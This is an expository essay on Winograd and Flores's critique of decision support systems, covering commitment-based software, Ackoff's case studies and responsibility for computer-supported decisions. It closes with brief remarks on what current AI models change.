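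But he agreed with Suchman that explicit labels suit some kinds of work better than others, that the people who do the work have to help design the categories, and that no set of categories captures everything that matters to them. In his experience, the tools had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People who already worked with forms tended to welcome the structure, while those used to ordinary email tended to resent it.

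The bookkeeping analogy supports having some shared categories, but not these particular ones. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that she had never disputed the usefulness of categories and was asking who got to define them. She thought The Coordinator's designers had presented managers' problems as everyone's. She also acknowledged that she had based her critique on what the designers wrote and had not studied the program in use. So neither she nor Winograd had shown how the program affected the people who worked with it.

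Winograd's own hospital example partly supports her worry. Kaasbøll had noted that nurses had reason to leave mistakes out of patient records, because patients might sue them and the hospital might punish them. A permanent list of broken promises could presumably have a similar effect, leading people to promise less or to make promises without recording them.

Flores and colleagues admitted in 1988 that the program depended on who held power. They had designed it mainly for organizations with stable roles, and it had been most successful where users felt fairly confident about their own position and knew, for example, which requests they could decline without fear of the consequences. A manager can rely on a promise only if the other person could have said no. If the subordinate on the Johnson bid cannot safely refuse, the manager learns very little from "OK" about whether the estimate will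 be ready on Friday.

### Later use

Flores went on to teach the method as a consultant. His firm billed about $50 million a year at its peak in 2000, according to *Fernando Flores wants to make you an offer*, a 2009 profile in strategy+business. His teams trained employees to answer a request with "I promise to deliver it by Friday" instead of "I'll get right to it." Charles Spinosa, a former executive of the firm, asked companies to list their ten main promises and say how many they would fulfil. The best companies guessed about 60 percent and ordinary ones about 30 percent.

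Clients reported large gains. A Chilean railway doubled the tonnage it carried within three years without adding staff. An IBM plant cut the time it needed to launch a new product from 14 days to seven, though it had already halved that time from 28 days before it hired Flores. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo told the magazine that Flores had inadvertently created "a business cult".

Jan Dietz also built on the theory with DEMO, a method for modelling organizations that he first presented in 1992. It describes an organization as people who enter into and carry out commitments, and distinguishes what they know from what they have to do. In *Demo or Practice* (2004), Dumay reported successful applications but found that neither DEMO nor the wider approach had entered the mainstream of information systems development. He thought it unclear whether the theory was to blame.

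### Whether commitments can replace decisions

Somebody still has to judge which promises to make. Winograd said that his diagram does not tell people what they should do. A subordinate who hears the request for the Johnson estimate can promise, decline or make a counter-offer, which is a set of alternatives of the kind Simon started from. Flores and Ludlow even described a conversation as a selection from a finite number of possibilities.

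Simon's theory can also explain the selection. Suppose the estimate takes twelve hours of work, and the subordinate has ten free hours before eight o'clock on Friday and fourteen before noon. Eight o'clock is too early, so the subordinate satisfices by offering noon, which is good enough.

Simon's theory explains less about what changes once the manager agrees. In his terms, the manager has a new premise, that the estimate will be there at noon, and can plan a meeting for the afternoon. But a forecast would have supplied the same premise. A manager who relies on a wrong forecast has been unlucky or badly informed, whereas one who was given a promise is entitled to an explanation if it is broken, and a subordinate who falls behind on Thursday ought to call. Winograd and Flores's account covers these obligations.

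Simon had relied on such an obligation himself. In his account of employment, the secretary agrees to take instructions, and that agreement is a promise. Winograd described employment in much the same way, with "You're hired" setting up a standing request to come to work each morning, which the manager never has to repeat.

The harder problem for Winograd and Flores is irresolution. They had criticized Simon for explaining only a late stage of deciding, but The Coordinator also gave most of its help at a late stage, once somebody knew what to request. It could have shown the clerk that the sales manager had not approved the discount, and it might have sped up the approval. It could not suggest that the firm stop requiring approval. People would have had to think of that in a conversation for possibilities, for which the program offered little more than ordinary email.

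## The dangers of decision support systems

The Coordinator was Winograd and Flores's alternative to decision support systems (DSS), a new kind of software around 1980. They listed six dangers of DSS in the fourth section of chapter 11. Some follow from their critique of Simon. Others had already worried people who accepted his view of management, including builders of such systems.

### What decision support systems were for

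Companies first used computers for routine paperwork such as payroll. In the 1960s they began to install management information systems (MIS), which turned the resulting data into regular reports for managers. These systems often disappointed. Flores and colleagues later argued that managers had never been short of data and that the reports tended to swamp them. The management scientist Russell Ackoff had made the same complaint two decades earlier in *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), which described a stock report of about 600 pages that circulated among managers every day.

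In *A Review and Critique of DSS*, Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992) trace the term "decision support system" (DSS) to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton. Gorry and Scott Morton adopted Simon's distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions but called them structured and unstructured. A program can find the problem, work out the options and select one in a structured task, but it can do none of these in an unstructured task. DSS were mainly for the semi-structured tasks in between, which a person and a computer could share.

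In *What are Decision Support Systems?*, Barbarie (1981) classified payroll as structured, a bank officer's investment decisions as semi-structured and the hiring of managers as unstructured. He added that designers fit an MIS to a task but a DSS to its user, who often cannot specify in advance what the system should do.

One early example appears in the papers, edited by Fick and Sprague, from a June 1980 meeting at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. A police sergeant in Santa Clara County, California, used a map on a screen to divide an area into beats. The sergeant could see the number of calls for help in each zone and quickly try different boundaries. In a later experiment, a mathematical optimization model produced a less satisfactory plan than the sergeant's.

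Sprague hoped that DSS would help with all three of Simon's phases, especially design, for which earlier systems had done little. At the same meeting, Peter Keen, another early DSS researcher, reported a more modest result from his review of 30 published descriptions of such systems. Users valued the systems for insight and better communication, but felt that they did not use them to make decisions. Managers often had an assistant operate the system.

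### Orientation to choosing and the assumption of relevance

A tool for comparing options encourages people to treat every problem as a choice between options. Winograd and Flores called this danger "orientation to choosing". At the firm with the late invoices, a program that ranked candidates for the vacant clerk's job would have kept the manager's attention on the candidates. The real cause of the delay was a discount approval that had taken eleven days, which the program would have had no way to represent.

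This warning follows from their critique of Simon, because a tool that concentrates on choice would do little harm if choice were most of a manager's job. Flores and colleagues repeated the warning in 1988. They thought much of the work on decision support systems was failing, along with work on expert systems, which apply rules gathered from specialists. Both relied on a well-established problem space, which Flores and colleagues believed managers rarely have.

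But people who accepted Simon's theory could make similar criticisms. Konsynski and colleagues used Simon's own phases to complain that research on DSS had concentrated on the choice phase and done less for the intelligence and design phases. They also complained that it had favored numbers over "soft" information such as rumors and legal opinions. A reader can therefore accept the warning without giving up Simon's theory.

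The "assumption of relevance" is the belief that whatever a system keeps track of must be what matters. Fick and Sprague had also warned of this danger in 1980, writing that a computer system might suit its task perfectly well and still draw so much attention to that task that people neglected others.

A bank's budgeting system, which Barbarie took from a book by Steven Alter, shows how this could happen. Every month the bank's comptrollers set limits on how far an expense could depart from its budget, in dollars and as a percentage. The program then listed only the expenses that exceeded these limits, and the managers responsible had to explain them. This spared the comptrollers from reading every transaction.

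Suppose a comptroller sets the limit at 10 percent. If an item with a monthly budget of $10,000 always runs 9 percent over, it never appears on the list, though it costs the bank an extra $10,800 a year. Slow service that drives customers away does not appear either, because it is not an expense. The bank still had detailed reports, but somebody would have needed a reason to look at them.

Simon's idea of subgoal identification predicts this danger too, because a short list of overspent items gives people an easy subgoal.

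Designers cannot avoid the problem by including everything managers ask for. Ackoff described an oil company whose marketing managers named almost seventy variables that might affect sales at a new service station. Market researchers added about half that number and found that about thirty-five of all the variables were statistically significant. A second team then made better predictions from a single variable, the flow of traffic. That team later explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping.

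Ackoff concluded that specifying the information needed for a decision requires a tested model that explains the situation. Winograd and Flores could accept this and still point out that somebody has to choose what to model. The company cannot learn from a forecast based on traffic whether it should be running service stations at all.

### Unintended transfer of power and unanticipated effects

A system's designers decide which facts it records and which rules it applies. If managers cannot check those choices, they hand over some of their authority without meaning to. Ackoff saw this at a company where one division had spent about $2 million on equipment for a computerized stock-control system. A year later the division asked to replace the equipment at several times the cost. The chairman of the board felt unable to judge the request and called Ackoff in.

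Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty parts and plotted their stock levels from old daily reports. For more than half of them, the program was using the maximum stock level as the reorder level. If a part had a maximum of 100 and was supposed to be reordered when only 20 were left, the program ordered more while about 100 were still on the shelf. The new system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly because of excess stock. At that rate the company would lose nearly as much in a year as it had spent on the equipment.

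The managers could have asked Ackoff's simple questions themselves. He thought they had not because they felt incompetent to question a computer. He also thought they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control. This is a single case, told by the consultant who found the error. But it supports the warning without relying on Heidegger's philosophy, and it concerns stock control, a kind of decision that Simon thought especially suitable for computers.

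Ackoff proposed training managers to evaluate a system before anyone installed it. Such training would probably have exposed the faulty reorder rule. It helps less when the designers have left something out, because managers who learn to check a system's rules may still think in its categories. The Coordinator carried the same risk, as Suchman argued when she asked who had chosen its categories.

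Systems can also have effects that nobody planned. Ackoff's example was a department store in which the merchandising department set prices and the purchasing department bought the goods. The store judged merchandising by its gross sales, so merchandising ordered enough stock for its most optimistic forecast. The store judged purchasing by how quickly stock sold, so purchasing bought only what it expected to sell. Each department could see what the other was doing.

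Suppose the optimistic forecast is always a fifth higher than the expected one. Merchandising asks for 120 coats, and purchasing buys 100. Merchandising finds out and raises the price until its optimistic forecast is also 100. At that price purchasing expects to sell 83, so it buys 83, and merchandising raises the price again. After ten price rises purchasing would buy only 16 coats. Ackoff wrote that the store would have bought and sold nothing if the process had continued. The store avoided this by forbidding the two departments to communicate.

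Ackoff admitted that he had caricatured the case. He blamed the way the store measured performance, which set the departments against each other. But a designer who expected better information to improve cooperation would have made things worse.

Unplanned effects can also be good. Keen found that people almost always used DSS in ways the designers had not intended, and that nobody could have predicted many of the most valuable uses. The warning about unanticipated effects does not depend on the critique of Simon. It applies to almost any technology, so by itself it gives a designer little guidance.

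### Obscured responsibilities

Winograd and Flores base their warning about responsibility on their claim that a computer cannot enter into a commitment. A subordinate who breaks the promise on the Johnson bid can apologize and make up for it, or lose the manager's trust.

If a program displays "Your estimate will be ready at noon" and the estimate isn't ready, it would be pointless to demand an apology from the program. The people who wrote its rules, entered its data and decided to rely on it made the commitment. If everyone talks as though the computer had decided, it is harder to see who should answer for the result.

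Something like this happened at the company with the faulty stock system. Ackoff reported that when he found the first mistake, the designer told him he had been lucky to hit on one of the few errors "made by the system". Yet somebody had written the rule, and other people had accepted its results for about a year.

Others have drawn a stricter conclusion from the same idea. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide, supposedly from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The post's only source for the slide is a post on Twitter. Winograd and Flores wanted computers designed to support what people do together, rather than kept out of management.

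*Expert behaviour and machines* (2013) quotes a later summary of Winograd and Flores's book that links commitment to skill. According to the summary, experts must know what to commit to, and computers, which process symbols without regard to context, have "no hope of becoming experts". AI models now match or outperform experts at many tasks, so this is wrong if expertise means performance. But the claim about responsibility does not depend on whether computers can be experts. Even if a program forecasts sales better than any manager, the firm's owners will still want an explanation from a person if the firm loses money.

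A stronger objection is that companies make promises too, although a company has no mind. They can do so because the law lets people sue them and collect damages. A country could in principle give a program its own money and let people sue it. If making a commitment only means taking on a role that other people recognize, the program might then qualify. If the speaker must also have something at stake, having money might not be enough. Winograd and Flores's warning requires only the weaker claim that people can currently hold a program's makers and users to account, but not the program itself.

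Simon's theory does not conflict with this warning. In his terms, the program supplies a manager with premises, but the theory leaves open who is responsible for them. The warning therefore follows from Winograd and Flores's account of commitment, and it would hold even if Simon were right about search.

Later writers have developed the point. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can obscure their moral responsibility for the results of their decisions by inserting technology into them, and that this "agency laundering" can be a distinct wrong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which is mainly about military systems, warns that accountability could erode if a system weakens its users' sense of responsibility.

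Requiring a person to approve each decision may not be enough. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) argues that the tool still shapes how that person exercises responsibility, which therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices. Giving the person more control is also risky, because they may not act on the analysts' ethical concerns. These arguments concern what can happen and do not show how often it does.

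### False belief in objectivity

Winograd and Flores also wrote, "One immediate consequence of concealing commitment is an illusion of objectivity" (p. 156). Once a figure is in a database, readers may no longer know who asserted it or whom to ask for the grounds.

Suppose a sales manager says a product might sell 400 units if a new shop opens in time. A clerk enters 400. Head office adds it to nine other managers' figures and reports expected sales of 4,130. The total looks more precise than any of the guesses behind it, and the report leaves out the condition about the shop.

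Michael Dempster, who summed up the IIASA meeting, called this the "hardening" of judgmental data as it moves up and out of an organization. He wanted systems to record where such figures came from, how reliable they were and what people had used them for. With a label such as "sales manager's guess, assumes the shop opens in May", head office would know whom to ask and about what.

Dempster saw this danger without philosophy, as anyone who has checked a suspicious number can. Winograd and Flores had a more radical point. They ended their list with a passage from Gadamer on prejudice, which implies that no label could record everything the sales manager took for granted. That may be true, but it applies equally to every figure, whereas Dempster's labels help head office decide which ones to check.

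### The field's own answers

The people who built DSS discussed several of these dangers before the book appeared. Flores took part in the IIASA meeting, so some of the overlap may be due to him. Dempster praised his idea of studying organizations through promises and requests.

In their introduction to the proceedings, Fick and Sprague wrote that in a complex situation neither managers nor anyone else generally knows what the managers want from a system. They therefore advised designers to start with a small set of important decisions and build a simple but complete system to support them. After the manager had used the system for a short time, the manager and designer would evaluate it, change it and repeat the process. Designers had to be willing to redraw the system's boundaries or even abandon it, and to ask whether the organization would benefit from a computer system at all.

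At the firm with the late invoices, the first version might help the manager compare candidates. If invoices were still late a month after the new clerk arrived, the next version could record how long each invoice spent on each desk, which would reveal the wait for approval. Revising the system this way answers much of the worry about relevance and unanticipated effects. Managers who help to change a system every few weeks are also less likely to be afraid to question it.

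It works only if whoever evaluates the program asks the right question. A manager who asked only whether the program had found a good clerk would be satisfied and might request a better way of ranking candidates. One discussion group at the meeting warned that if designers simply gave users what they wanted, they might produce acceptable systems that supported poor ways of deciding.

Flores's group rejected its assignment to set out aims and a program for research. Its members wrote that managers always live with perplexity and act without full understanding, and that any attempt to give decision support systems a definite form would deny this. They considered the issue ethical, not technical. Fick and Sprague's advice was more useful to someone who had to build a system, though it also assumed that nobody would fully understand the problem at the start.

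Short cycles help less with responsibility. A system that several people have changed twenty times may fit its users well, but finding out who introduced a mistake will be harder. Designers would have to record who changed what and why, much as Dempster wanted for data.

### Experiments, and what AI has changed

Konsynski and colleagues describe a 1988 review by Sharda and others of twelve laboratory studies in which participants ran simulated businesses with or without a decision support system (DSS). DSS users earned higher profits in six of the studies and lower profits in one, and the other five found no significant difference. Two studies found that DSS users took longer to decide, and two found that the system did not make them more confident.

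These results modestly favor DSS, but they provide little evidence about whether Winograd and Flores were right. The games' designers had already decided what the problem was and that profit would measure success. Konsynski and colleagues themselves held that a problem with an unequivocal measure of quality is best considered structured, which would put it outside the proper scope of DSS.

A better test of the warnings about choosing and relevance would use a problem whose best solution lies outside the program's options. Researchers could give two groups the vacancy, the three candidates and a file of old invoices, and let only one group use a program that ranks the candidates. If Winograd and Flores were right, fewer people using the program would notice the delay in approving discounts.

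The programs in those studies were also far more limited than current AI models. A DSS of the 1980s compared options within a model somebody had built. An AI model can start from a loose description of a problem, propose options nobody listed and raise the possibility that the vacancy doesn't need filling. If the manager gives it the invoices, it may well find the eleven days. So computers no longer need people to define a problem space in advance, and orientation to choosing is less of a built-in limit than it was in 1986.

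The assumption of relevance is harder to avoid. Someone still has to ask about the invoices and decide which records to provide. A manager who uploads only the three applications and asks for a ranking will probably get one, perhaps with an easily ignored question about the job.

Responsibility has become harder to assign. Ackoff could trace the company's losses to one faulty rule that somebody had written. When an AI model gives bad advice, there is often no such rule, and the developer, the firm and the employee who typed the question may all have contributed. The manager who acts on the advice still owes colleagues an explanation, but may know less about where it came from than the managers in Ackoff's story could have learned by plotting old reports on graph paper.
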